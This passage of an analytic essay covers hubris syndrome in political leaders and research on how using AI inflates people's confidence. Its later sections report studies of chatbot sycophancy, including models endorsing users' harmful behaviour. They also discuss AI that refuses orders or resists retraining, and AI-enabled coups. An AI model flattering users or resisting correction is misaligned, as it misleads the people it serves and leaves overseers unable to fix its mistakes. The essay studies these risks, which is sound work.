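Every case on the list is subject to hindsight bias, a common problem in case studies. Anyone who knows that Chamberlain failed to prevent a war with Hitler will easily find misplaced confidence in his letters. Owen and Davidson also didn't use the same method to assess the leaders' behaviour before they took office, so they couldn't show that any of them had acquired the signs in office. A better study would give raters descriptions of each leader's behaviour from before and after taking office, in random order, with names, dates and outcomes removed.

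Owen was also not a detached observer, since he had led his party against Thatcher in the 1987 election. According to Russell, the psychiatrist Simon Wessely asked whether the most telling insights came from Owen the doctor or Owen the politician.

In *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, Selten (2023) judged hubris syndrome by the criteria that Robins and Guze proposed in 1970 for establishing a psychiatric diagnosis: clinical description, laboratory study, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up and family studies.

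Selten thinks Owen and Davidson describe the syndrome very well, but he points out that some of their signs combine several symptoms and that 12 of the 14 involve grandiosity. He proposes a simpler definition, which requires that a person become grandiose after gaining great power or success, and also irresponsible, impulsive, reckless or bad at planning. This is an improvement, because a vain but careful leader would no longer qualify. His laboratory evidence comes from studies of leaders' language.

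Owen considers excluding other disorders the most important challenge, and narcissistic personality disorder the hardest to exclude. That disorder normally begins by early adulthood, whereas hubris syndrome should begin later, after the person has gained power. But narcissistic personality disorder may not be so fixed. Owen cites research in which only about half the people with the disorder still met the criteria at follow-up, while 4 of 20 patients met them only later. A leader who becomes grandiose at 55 might therefore have ordinary narcissism that appeared late rather than hubris syndrome. *Child, family, and narcissistic political leadership* notes that hubris and narcissism overlap and that researchers haven't established how they are related.

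Owen has practical reasons for separating hubris syndrome from narcissistic disorder. He says leaders would hate being called narcissists, and he doubts the syndrome would get the attention it deserves if it were classed as a type of that disorder. These are good reasons for choosing a name, but they aren't evidence of a separate condition.

If the signs of hubris syndrome faded when leaders lost power, that would be some of the best evidence that power had caused them, but Selten found no systematic follow-up of leaders with the syndrome. Owen's examples conflict. He thinks that Bush's hubris abated in retirement, but also that the failures in Afghanistan and Iraq had already reduced it, so failure, not the loss of power, may have been the cause. He describes Blair as seeming just as hubristic three years after leaving office. Selten also says that anecdotal evidence suggests leaders often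 continue to lack self-criticism after losing power. He considers family studies of little use, since great power rarely comes to more than one member of a family.

Selten concludes that there is enough evidence to consider including the syndrome in the classifications. This seems premature, because the syndrome meets few of Robins and Guze's criteria beyond having a good description. Experts haven't shown they can agree on who has it, and Selten admits that affected leaders are very unlikely to cooperate with researchers. He suggests following successful young politicians and business people over time, or asking a group of experts to monitor leaders who have governed for more than eight or ten years. Following young politicians would be more informative, because it would show what they were like before they had power.

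Russell also set aside the cases of Bush and Blair because they were too recent, although much of Owen's evidence came from them. He objected that none of the fourteen signs is necessary for the diagnosis, so two leaders could both qualify without sharing any of them. He would ask instead whether a leader has begun to make unwise and risky decisions as an excessive reaction to stress, such as the threat of war. People close to the leader would have to judge this without letting their opinion of the policy sway them, which would be difficult for anyone in politics.

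Russell's version also shifts the suspected cause from power to stress. If the stress of an impending war makes a prime minister reckless, it might do the same to a general or an ambassador, and power would matter mainly because powerful people face more crises. Owen also says that wars seem to bring on hubris in some leaders, so it is hard to separate the effects of power from those of stress in his cases. Others doubt that medicine is the right approach, and Russell quotes MacSuibhne's objection that "the problem of leaders growing out of control is a political one".

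### Looking for hubris in speeches

Speeches avoid some of the problems with biographies, because a computer's count of a leader's words isn't influenced by what happened to the leader later. Peter Garrard, a neurologist, had already used parliamentary records to look for early dementia in Harold Wilson. The University of Southampton's *Changing language in Harold Wilson's Commons speeches indicates cognitive deterioration* (2008) reports significant changes in Wilson's language, though Garrard called the analysis preliminary. Wilson later developed Alzheimer's disease, so Garrard could compare the changes with a medical diagnosis, but there is no such diagnosis for hubris.

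Garrard and his colleagues then compared the speeches of Thatcher and Blair with those of John Major, whom they judged not to have the syndrome. They expected a reckless leader's language to become less predictable, and measured this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

p is each word's share of the text, and the sum runs over all the different words. A speaker who used only four words, all equally often, would have an entropy of 2 bits. If one word made up 70% of the text and the others 10% each, the entropy would fall to 1.36 bits, because a listener could usually guess the next word.

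Garrard and colleagues found that the entropy of all three prime ministers' language fluctuated, but that it rose for Thatcher and Blair during periods when they were supposedly hubristic. Over time, Blair used "I", "me" and "sure" more, and both he and Thatcher used "we shall" less. The ratio of "we" to "I" was higher throughout both their premierships than at any point in Major's, and it was especially high for Blair.

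In Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013), Garrard describes the syndrome as "a radical change in a person's outlook, style and attitude" after gaining power. A ratio of "we" to "I" that was high "throughout", including at the start, is a problem for the theory because it may only show that Thatcher and Blair spoke differently from Major. Blair's increasing use of "I" would also lower the ratio unless his use of "we" increased even faster.

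Circumstances could also explain the difference. Thatcher and Blair usually had large majorities and fairly united parties, so they could say "we" with some confidence, while Major spent years fighting his own MPs over Europe. The periods of supposed hubris also included wars, when leaders talk about different things and often speak for the whole nation. The study can't rule out these explanations, because it covered only three prime ministers and one of the researchers chose which two to classify as hubristic.

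A high ratio doesn't necessarily suggest arrogance. *Comparing the language style of heads of state*, a study of speeches during the COVID-19 pandemic, treats frequent use of "we" as a sign of communal feeling and bonding.

Magyari, Pléh and colleagues (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, looked for the same pattern in four Hungarian prime ministers. They used 454 short replies and interventions in parliament between 1998 and 2018, choosing unprepared remarks so as to avoid the work of speechwriters. Hungarian speakers often leave out the pronoun because the verb ending shows who is acting, so the researchers counted both. These are the percentages of first-person forms that were plural:

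| Prime minister | Pronouns | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Medgyessy, 2002–04 | 31% | 32% |
| Gyurcsány, first term | 23% | 30% |
| Gyurcsány, second term | 54% | 45% |
| Bajnai, 2009–10 | 38% | 36% |
| Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Orbán, 2010–14 | 57% | 46% |
| Orbán, 2014–18 | 54% | 40% |

Both Gyurcsány and Orbán used more plural forms in their second terms, and the increase was statistically significant for both pronouns and verbs. This is better evidence than the British comparison because it shows a change within the same people. But some of the counts are small. For example, Gyurcsány's first-term figure is based on only 26 pronouns, six of them plural.

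Magyari and colleagues suggest that long periods in office may make leaders more hubristic, but Orbán spent the eight years between his first two terms in opposition. His share of plural forms didn't rise further in his third term, although he had by then governed for four more years with a huge majority. Gyurcsány's increase came in a term when his authority was collapsing, after a leaked recording in which he admitted to lying about the economy. A re-elected leader also has a record to defend, and it is natural to do so with phrases like "we built the road". The study included no separate measure of hubristic behaviour, so its results can't show whether a leader said "we" out of arrogance or to defend his record.

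In *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris*, Akstinaite, Garrard and Sadler-Smith (2022) explored whether machine learning could recognise hubris in how chief executives speak. Selten takes the results to suggest that it can. Magyari and colleagues cite related work that associated the use of "we" with hubris and "you" with narcissism, which might help to tell the two apart.

But a program trained on people already labelled hubristic learns to reproduce those labels, even if they reflect which companies failed or whom journalists disliked. To show that it detects hubris, researchers would have to use it on the speeches of new chief executives and check whether it predicts their later mistakes, such as the expensive acquisitions that overconfident executives tend to make.

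### Term limits, medical reports and toe-holders

Owen and Davidson think the most immediate hope for preventing hubris syndrome lies in political systems, such as the American limit of two presidential terms, and in holding leaders accountable for their actions. Selten wants a worldwide ban on leaders staying in power for more than eight years.

Owen and Davidson's own cases provide little support for such a limit. Lloyd George governed for less than six years and Chamberlain for three, so the limit wouldn't have affected either. Bush invaded Iraq in his third year as president, and Blair joined him in his sixth as prime minister. Only Thatcher would have had to leave before her hubris was supposedly at its worst.

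A better justification for term limits is that they stop leaders from entrenching themselves. This justification holds even if power has no effect on a leader's mind. But term limits also remove experienced leaders, and a leader in a final term no longer has to fear the voters.

Lord David Owen has also campaigned for more openness about leaders' health. His *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome* mentions his 2008 article calling for the public to see the medical records of future world leaders. Russell supports another of Owen's proposals, that a personal doctor treat the leader in confidence and a second, officially appointed doctor report to the public. A second doctor's reports might have helped during the Suez crisis of 1956, when Anthony Eden was seriously ill and taking pills that combined an amphetamine with a barbiturate.

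Having an official doctor publish reports on a prime minister's health would do much less about hubris syndrome than about other illnesses. No blood test or scan can detect the syndrome, and Owen and Davidson diagnose it only in leaders without certain other illnesses. The doctor could report little more than that the prime minister had become arrogant, which the opposition already says regularly. Publishing medical reports might also discourage leaders from seeking treatment.

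Owen's most distinctive remedy is the toe-holder, a trusted person who tells the leader unwelcome truths. The term comes from Louis Howe, who advised Franklin Roosevelt for decades and felt free to call him a damned fool. In The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators*, Owen writes that toe-holders work alongside leaders and hold them back, rather than mentoring them. He cites Roosevelt, who announced his disastrous plan to add six judges to the Supreme Court ten months after Howe died in April 1936, and Lloyd George, who fell from power the year after Bonar Law left his cabinet in March 1921. He also cites Clementine Churchill, who wrote to her husband in 1940 to warn him that his contempt would soon stop people from offering him any ideas.

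These examples are better evidence than they may seem. A leader's growing arrogance can drive out a frank adviser before a terrible decision. But Howe died, Bonar Law resigned because of poor health and Whitelaw left after a stroke, so arrogance probably didn't cause any of these departures.

But Owen chose the examples because he already knew things had gone wrong. Roosevelt had also just won a landslide, which might have emboldened him even if Howe had lived. Owen quotes the historian Jeff Shesol, who argues that hubris alone can't explain the court plan because a national consensus was growing that something had to be done about the Court. A proper test would list every close adviser who died or fell ill while a leader was in office, and compare the leader's decisions before and after with those of leaders who kept their advisers.

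However, leaders can usually ignore or dismiss toe-holders. In *Psychiatry and politicians*, Owen (2011) says a banker told him that anyone who argued his bank was on the wrong course before the financial crisis would have lost his job. Owen therefore also looks to independent directors, who can dismiss an uncontrollable chief executive.

Freedman similarly argues that democracies can check extreme behaviour, though imperfectly. All four British prime ministers on Owen and Davidson's list left office after losing the support of their own MPs or coalition partners. But by then Chamberlain had trusted Hitler at Munich and Blair had taken Britain into Iraq.

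## What using AI does to people's confidence in themselves

A prime minister who gets rid of every frank adviser still has to work through people, and some of them may object. Someone who gives orders to an AI assistant doesn't have to work through people who may object. Fast and Schroeder (2020), in *Power and decision making*, asked whether commanding such an assistant affects people the way power over other people does. Fast had already worked on experiments about power and confidence, including the one in which people chose whether to roll a die themselves.

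Fast and Schroeder think power can influence decisions by focusing people on their goals and by making them act as they think someone in their role should. Both could happen with an assistant that seems like a low-ranking human. The owner of the online shop might become more single-minded about catching cheats once software does the checking, and he might start behaving like a boss if the software has a name and answers politely. But Fast and Schroeder are unsure whether feeling powerful over AI would have the same consequences as feeling powerful over people, and they have called for research.

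Power is usually defined as control over things that others value, so the owner probably has no power over his software. He does have power over his customers, and the software extends it. A good experiment would randomly assign people a human assistant, a software assistant or no assistant, then measure their confidence and how much weight they gave to advice. Much of the research since 2020 has instead studied chatbots that answer questions, which are more like advisers than subordinates. These studies can show whether using AI makes people more confident in themselves, but any increase may not come from a feeling of power.

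### Needing other people less

An owner who replaces his staff with software no longer commands them but gains independence from them. Lammers, Stoker and Stapel compared these two kinds of power in a 2009 experiment with 113 people. Those who recalled having influence over others (social power) stereotyped people less, while those who recalled being free from others' influence (personal power) stereotyped them more. Both kinds of power increased approach behaviour. The difference in stereotyping makes some sense, because a manager who is responsible for her staff has a reason to see them as individuals that someone who needs nobody lacks.

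In 2011, Diederik Stapel admitted to inventing data, and investigators later found fraud in dozens of his papers. That is a good reason to rely on an independent repetition of this experiment, although it doesn't show that anyone invented the data for the original. Mayiwar and Lai (2019) repeated it with 295 people in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*. Social power again led to less stereotyping than personal power, but the difference was much smaller than in the original, and neither group differed significantly from a control group. Mayiwar and Lai did not find the effects on approach behaviour.

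*Social and Personal Power*, a reply by members of the original team, argues that the new results largely support theirs. It attributes the weaker effect to an unreliable measure of stereotyping. This could be right, because if half the variation in a measure is noise, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations will look like one of about 0.35. The reply also says the replication confirmed that the two kinds of power produce similar levels of approach behaviour. But the levels would also be similar if neither kind had any effect, as the comparison with the control group suggests. The reply attributes the control-group result to a change in the instructions.

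The comparison with the control group therefore gives no good evidence that independence makes people stereotype others more. The replication also primed participants by having them recall an experience, so it can't show what happens to an owner who hasn't needed an employee for five years.

### Twenty problems from a law-school test

The best-known study of AI and self-assessment is by Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model) in a window beside each problem. Participants had to consult it at least once per problem but could give whatever answer they liked. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had solved, how many they would have solved without AI and how many ChatGPT would have solved by itself. These are the averages:

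| | Participants' estimate | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| People without AI | 11.6 | 9.5 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |

The score without AI comes from 3,543 people who had taken the same test in an earlier study. The participants scored about 3.5 points higher than that group and overestimated their own scores by about the same amount.

The table suggests that participants mainly overestimated ChatGPT, though the researchers are also right to describe this as people overestimating their own performance. Participants thought ChatGPT would solve about four more problems than it did, and most of them relied on it heavily. (The estimate for ChatGPT is slightly too high because some people must have entered numbers above 20, judging by how much the answers vary.) Participants already expected to solve 16.0 problems with its help before they started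 the test, so most of the error was there from the beginning. Fernandes and colleagues also cite studies in which people overestimated how much a sham AI system had helped them.

Using ChatGPT didn't make participants think they were better at logic. Before the test, they expected to solve 11.6 problems on average without AI. After working through 20 problems with ChatGPT's help, their average estimate was still 11.6, though one session may be too short to change such an opinion. The estimate was probably too high both times, as people tend to overrate themselves on this test even when they haven't used AI.

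People were also bad at telling which of their answers were wrong. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. Someone who checked only the answers she felt unsure about would therefore miss many of her mistakes.

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which 452 people worked with or without AI and could earn a bonus for estimating their scores correctly. The AI group again scored higher and overestimated its scores despite the bonus, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the error.

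In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated their scores by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7, although Dolan writes that strong and weak performers inflated theirs by similar amounts. Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model treats everyone as equally biased because someone who scores 16 out of 20 has little room to overestimate. Of the three kinds of AI literacy they measured, only technical understanding was reliably linked to overestimating one's score, and its correlation of 0.21 accounts for about 4% of the variation. This qualifies what Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

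The overestimate might disappear with a better model. If ChatGPT had solved 19 of the 20 problems, participants who copied its answers would have scored about 19, and an estimate of 16.5 would have been too low, though people might also expect more from a better model. But even someone who correctly predicts a score of 19 with AI may not know how well she would do without it.

### Why good output misleads people about their own skill

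Without AI, people can learn something about their ability from the quality of their work. A trainee teacher who writes a confused lesson plan has reason to think that he doesn't yet understand the subject, but he can learn very little about his understanding from a clear plan that AI wrote for him. Koch (2026) argues in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* that people still judge themselves by the output when they use AI, so their opinion of their ability rises faster than their ability does.

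Koch describes experiments with 301 people that help explain how this happens. Longer explanations from an AI made people more confident in its answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The trainee may also find an explanation easy to follow and conclude that he could have produced it. And when AI solves a hard problem in a few seconds, he doesn't get stuck on it himself, so he misses a warning that he might be wrong.

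People can also pick up confidence from the AI itself. In another experiment that Koch describes, people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI displayed, and the effect lasted after they stopped using it. This is more direct evidence than the law-school study that AI can change how people see themselves. In the law-school study, participants' estimates of their unaided ability stayed the same. Perhaps a system that displays its confidence level affects people more than one that only gives answers.

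In a field experiment with 994 students, those who practised mathematics with a standard chatbot did 48% better than others during practice, but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A student who judged her ability by her practice scores would have greatly overestimated it. A version of the chatbot designed to make students think for themselves avoided most of the harm to exam results.

But people don't always become overconfident when they use AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared five groups, 704 people in total, who predicted their scores on a final test. Participants in every group did better than they had predicted. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 points on average, and those who had used AI without special guidance underestimated theirs by 0.53. The differences among the five groups were small enough to be due to chance. If the difference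 between these two groups is real, AI made people more confident and slightly better at predicting their scores.

### Surer of themselves, but easily led

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested what happens when the AI is often wrong. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A typical puzzle of this kind asks for the price of a ball when a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Ten cents comes to mind first, but the answer is five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

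People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access to the AI solved 71% when it was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong, even though they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When the AI gave them a wrong answer, they adopted it 80% of the time. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone, so the drop from 46% to 32% is a better measure of the harm.

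Access to AI raised average confidence from 65% to 77%. If the AI was wrong about half the time, accuracy rose only from 46% to about 51%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 20 percentage points to 26. People who had received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

Power is supposed to make people more confident and therefore less willing to take advice, but Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident while taking a lot of advice from AI. If they were overconfident, it was because they trusted the AI, and participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The shop owner could therefore accept his software's mistakes very easily, even if his employees find him hard to persuade.

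The experiment exaggerates one danger, because few people would keep using an assistant that got half of such simple puzzles wrong. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This changed how well they did overall, but a faulty AI still made them less accurate. An owner who closes a customer's account may never find out whether the customer was cheating, so he would usually get less feedback than the people in that experiment.

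### Managers forecast a share price

Parra-Moyano and colleagues showed nearly 300 executives and managers recent share prices for the chip-maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later, according to a Harvard Business Review summary quoted in Ethical Psychology's *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (2025). Half could then ask ChatGPT about the shares, and the other half could talk to their peers. The ChatGPT group became more optimistic and more confident than the peer group, and made worse forecasts.

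The accuracy result is weaker than the number of participants suggests. They all forecast the same price, so only one outcome determined whose forecasts were better. If Nvidia's shares had soared that month, the optimists might have been more accurate. A better test would use hundreds of companies and several different months. The participants also used a version of ChatGPT that is now well over a year old.

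The result for confidence doesn't depend on what happened to the shares. But the experiment had no group that reconsidered its forecasts alone, and discussion with peers made managers more conservative. So sceptical colleagues may explain as much of the difference between the groups as ChatGPT does. In that case, the main danger of AI would be that managers consult it instead of someone who might disagree with them.

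These colleagues were peers, who probably had little to lose by disagreeing. The chief executive whose finance director adjusts his estimates to please her may not get much scepticism from her staff. To find out whether AI would make her more overconfident, researchers would have to compare it with the advice she actually gets.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

AI systems can flatter anyone, not only chief executives. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it arises partly because developers train the systems on feedback from users, who tend to like agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured it in 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They gave the models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of things people had done or were considering, and counted how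 often the replies endorsed the user's behaviour.

Cheng and colleagues report that the models endorsed the user's behaviour 49% more often than humans did. This wording probably understates the difference. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the behaviour 39% of the time, and a 49% increase on that would be 58%. But the study's chart seems to show differences in percentage points, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reads it this way. On this reading, the models endorsed it about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as humans.

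The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 Reddit disputes in which readers had voted that the user was in the wrong. They endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful behaviour, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The human answers in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint came from popular Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. Strangers on Reddit may be much harsher than a friend, and certainly harsher than an employee talking to the boss. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI is more sycophantic than the people a powerful person usually talks to.

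Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test how sycophancy affects them. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either supported them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or frank. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

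In the live conversations, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they had been. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

None of the experiments had a group that received no advice, so frank replies may have caused the difference by making people less sure they were right. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been right, so some people may have become more confident in a correct judgment.

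In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. This made no significant difference, so the main difference between AI and a human flatterer may be that AI is available to everyone at any hour. The preprint also suggests how the effect might work. The sycophantic chatbot's replies less often mentioned the other person or how that person might see things. If the head of the school asks such a chatbot about her quarrel with the trainee, it may leave her as ignorant of his side as before, even if power has not changed her.

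### Better than average, and well supplied with facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments with 3,285 people and includes the kind of control group that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Hedrih (2026) describes the first experiment in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Some participants discussed gun control with a chatbot that the researchers had told to support their views, others discussed it with one told to question them, and the control group chatted about cats and dogs. The later experiments used other political issues and newer models, including GPT-5.

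Sycophantic chatbots made people hold more extreme opinions with more certainty. They also led people to rate themselves higher, compared with the average person, on several desirable traits. This result bears more closely on self-confidence than the law-school study, which concerned how well people thought they had done with help. Hedrih gives no figures for the size or duration of the effect, and people's higher opinion of themselves may fade within hours.

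The third experiment separated praise from information. Some sycophantic chatbots gave facts that supported the participant's opinion, while others only said the participant was right. The facts did more to increase people's certainty, and the praise did more to increase their enjoyment of the conversation.

A chatbot could therefore make people overconfident even if its answers were accurate and it never flattered them. Suppose the chief executive asks for reasons why her $50 million product will succeed and gets eight, all of them true. She may become surer of her estimate that it has a 55% chance of success without learning that only 40% of similar products succeed.

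Participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the ones that disagreed with them as very biased. An experienced chief executive may discount a compliment from a deputy who wants promotion, but she has less reason to discount agreement from a machine she considers neutral. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

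### Can AI make people doubt themselves when they should?

The chatbots that disagreed with people made them less certain and their opinions less extreme. This helps only people who were too certain to begin with. If a chatbot argues a well-calibrated forecaster down from 80% confidence to 60%, she becomes underconfident. To show that criticism from AI improves judgment, researchers would have to ask questions with known answers, instead of asking for political opinions, and check that people lose confidence mainly in their wrong answers.

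Koch describes research in which people became better at monitoring their own judgment and deciding what to delegate when an AI's explanations made clear how its reasoning differed from theirs. Such explanations seem more useful than general disagreement because they show the user where the mistake might be. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, some participants received feedback intended to make them reflect on their own thinking. The feedback reduced their reliance on AI, but they didn't predict their test scores significantly better than the other groups did.

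Lowering people's confidence may also do harm. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities put more effort into checking its work. But in a study of 249 people, those who overestimated their own competence relied too little on good advice from AI. Knowing which cases she is good at helps a doctor judge when to overrule an AI's recommendation and when to doubt herself and accept it.

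Even a chatbot that criticised people well would help only those who kept using it. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot that gave them more and were more willing to use it again. The shop owner can get rid of a chatbot's criticism by changing a setting, whereas a prime minister who gets tired of a frank adviser has to dismiss someone, and others may notice.

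## The argument that people with AI-amplified power will doubt themselves least

If criticism is this easy to switch off, the people who command the most capable AI may end up doubting themselves least. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. AI gives some people far greater means of carrying out their decisions.
2. The people who obtain those means are unusually confident to begin with.
3. Having the means makes them more confident still.
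4. AI that does as it is told replaces people who would have objected.
5. Therefore, self-doubt will be weakest where mistakes cost most.

Premises 1 and 4 depend on how companies build AI and who gets to use it, so a law or a design decision could make them false. Premises 2 and 3 are psychological, and the evidence for both is patchy. The study of stock options found that some chief executives were overconfident, but it didn't compare chief executives with anyone else. The experiments in which power raised people's confidence mostly had them write about having power. Even if all four premises are true, weak self-doubt does harm only when people are wrong more often than they think.

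The argument can also lose both psychological premises and still be worrying. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the owner of the online shop is wrong about which customers are cheating, and that if he is wrong, every account he closes belongs to an innocent person. These figures are invented:

| | Accounts closed | Chance that nobody catches a mistake | Innocent customers affected, on average |
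|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks close the accounts | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| Obedient software closes them | 10,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Obedient software closes them, but the owner tests his idea first | 10,000 | 20% | 200 |

Replacing the clerks with software makes the average harm 200 times as great, even if the owner is no more confident than before. His confidence still matters because, once nobody else objects, only his own doubt can make him test the idea on a few customers first. In this example, that test prevents 80% of the harm.

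### Judgment in situations it wasn't formed for

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has made a related argument that doesn't depend on power making anyone more confident. He set it out in two posts from December 2018, according to *Human-AI Safety*, an index of posts on the forum LessWrong. He calls the dangers he describes "human safety problems".

Dai starts from a known weakness of machine learning, which is that a program trained on examples can fail badly on cases unlike them. One that has only seen cows in fields may not recognise a cow on a beach. Dai thinks human values may fail in the same way. AI could give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development can't keep up, and their values might then give essentially random answers. This could happen even if the AI were aligned with its user, meaning that it was trying to do what the user wanted.

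The head teacher, for example, learned what is fair by dealing with sixty teachers and their pupils. If she commanded an AI system that decided what every child in the country would study, she might have no sense of what was fair, or a firm sense that was no better than a guess. This could happen even if she hadn't become arrogant or stopped caring about people. Dai's own example is a computer game in which creatures that seem to be conscious have evolved by accident. Instincts formed among people and animals don't help much in deciding whether it is wrong to switch the game off, or whether it matters if the player saves it first or if identical copies are running elsewhere.

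Dai also worries that an AI system sincerely trying to help the head work out what she valued might produce a wrong but extremely convincing argument. Other people could also deliberately use their own AI to change her values. He thinks such manipulation is easier to carry out than to defend against, because a manipulator can easily check whether it has worked, while a defender has to tell it apart from useful information.

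Several people who replied to Dai were less worried. One pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in, and should help people notice when a situation is too strange for their instincts. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said both can be wrong in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want. Another commenter trusted instinct more than reasoning, because someone following a grand theory of society may conclude that a whole class of people should be killed, even though it feels wrong.

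Someone else asked how a person's values could be wrong, since there seems to be nothing to compare them with. Dai replied that some values are more arbitrary than others. He sees no reason to treat a preference as what a person really wants if it appears only because their values have broken down in a strange situation, which he compares to a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

The most relevant disagreement was about who could solve the problem. One researcher suggested giving AI new tasks gradually and having it ask for approval before doing anything people would find crazy. The researcher thought an AI system could easily learn that power corrupts, but was very pessimistic that it would help users examine their values if they saw no need to. The solution would therefore be mainly to persuade people to be careful. Dai doubted that enough people would agree, and pointed out that careful users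 might lose out to reckless ones.

If the researcher is right, the remedy works best for people who already doubt themselves, but premises 2 and 3 imply that powerful people are the least likely to do so. For example, a chief executive who is sure of her values won't ask her software to question them.

Dai's argument rests on an analogy, and he has said he would like empirical evidence of how serious the problem is. The analogy is plausible because people make worse decisions in unfamiliar situations. But unlike a program that can't recognise a cow on a beach, people can notice that they are confused, wait and ask others. We don't know how well they do this when they have great power and little time.

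### Rulers who no longer need people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, takes premise 4 furthest. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do all this work while being loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing, and a ruler could replace even the allies who helped him take over. The AI they describe is much more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

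This affects self-doubt because a ruler who needs people has to persuade at least some of them. A president who wants his generals to support an invasion must give them reasons, and may discover while doing so that the reasons are poor. If he could order machines to invade, he would never have to explain himself. He would also lose the warning that comes when subordinates refuse.

However, a dictator who replaced his officials with accurate software could also become better informed. Officials who fear for their jobs or lives may hide how unpopular he is, but he might learn it from the software, as long as nobody had trained it to please him. He would then make fewer mistakes out of ignorance, though nobody could stop him from making others.

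### Does wide access solve the problem?

Power is asymmetric control, so AI that everyone has may not give anyone more power over others. If the shop owner's software closes a customer's account, the customer's software can draft an appeal and look for other people with the same complaint. The owner and the customer can both do more than before, but the owner hasn't necessarily gained an advantage. If wide access works like this, premise 1 is false for most users of AI.

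However, the owner still controls the accounts, and software doesn't give the customer the same control over him. Access may also be unequal even when two people use the same model, because one might afford a single copy and the other a million. And wide access doesn't protect strangers from someone with a capable hacking tool, who could do them enormous damage without ever having been in charge of anyone. Such a person would have amplified means without much power in the usual sense, so research on managers and presidents might not apply to them.

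### Building AI that can refuse

Companies also decide how obedient their AI is. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's approaches. OpenAI's Model Spec is a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude is more an account of the character the company wants Claude to have. The constitution describes an illegitimate seizure of power by any group, including Anthropic, as one of the worst possible outcomes.

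Forethought doesn't expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal by default, since it thinks people will press for systems that obey the law, especially in armies and governments. But a head of state could press for systems that put his orders first.

AI that can refuse would still differ from a human staff, because copies of one model would tend to respond in the same way. If twenty clerks decide independently and each has a 10% chance of refusing an order, the owner will probably meet at least one refusal. With twenty copies of a model that has the same 10% chance, the chance of any refusal stays close to 10%. But when the copies do refuse, they stop the order completely, which one clerk can't do.

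Building AI that resists people is also risky. Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it is willing to let its creator modify its preferences. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* explains that this is desirable because developers may not get those preferences right the first time. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* discusses the complaint that people who worry about AI are impossible to reassure, because they worry if a model resists attempts to change its values, but also worry that someone could easily turn it evil if it doesn't. The dilemma is real, because a model that resists a tyrant's changes might also resist the correction of a serious mistake.

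One way to soften the dilemma is to build AI that can refuse an order but doesn't resist retraining. The shop owner's software could refuse to close accounts on thin evidence and still let its developer retrain it. Customers would then have some protection from the owner, unless he switched to a product that refused less. But the refusals would do little to protect anyone from the head of the company that makes the software, who could order engineers to train them away. Built-in refusals are therefore weakest against the people with the most control over AI, unless somebody outside the company can check what it trains its models to do.

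### Correction by failures and rivals

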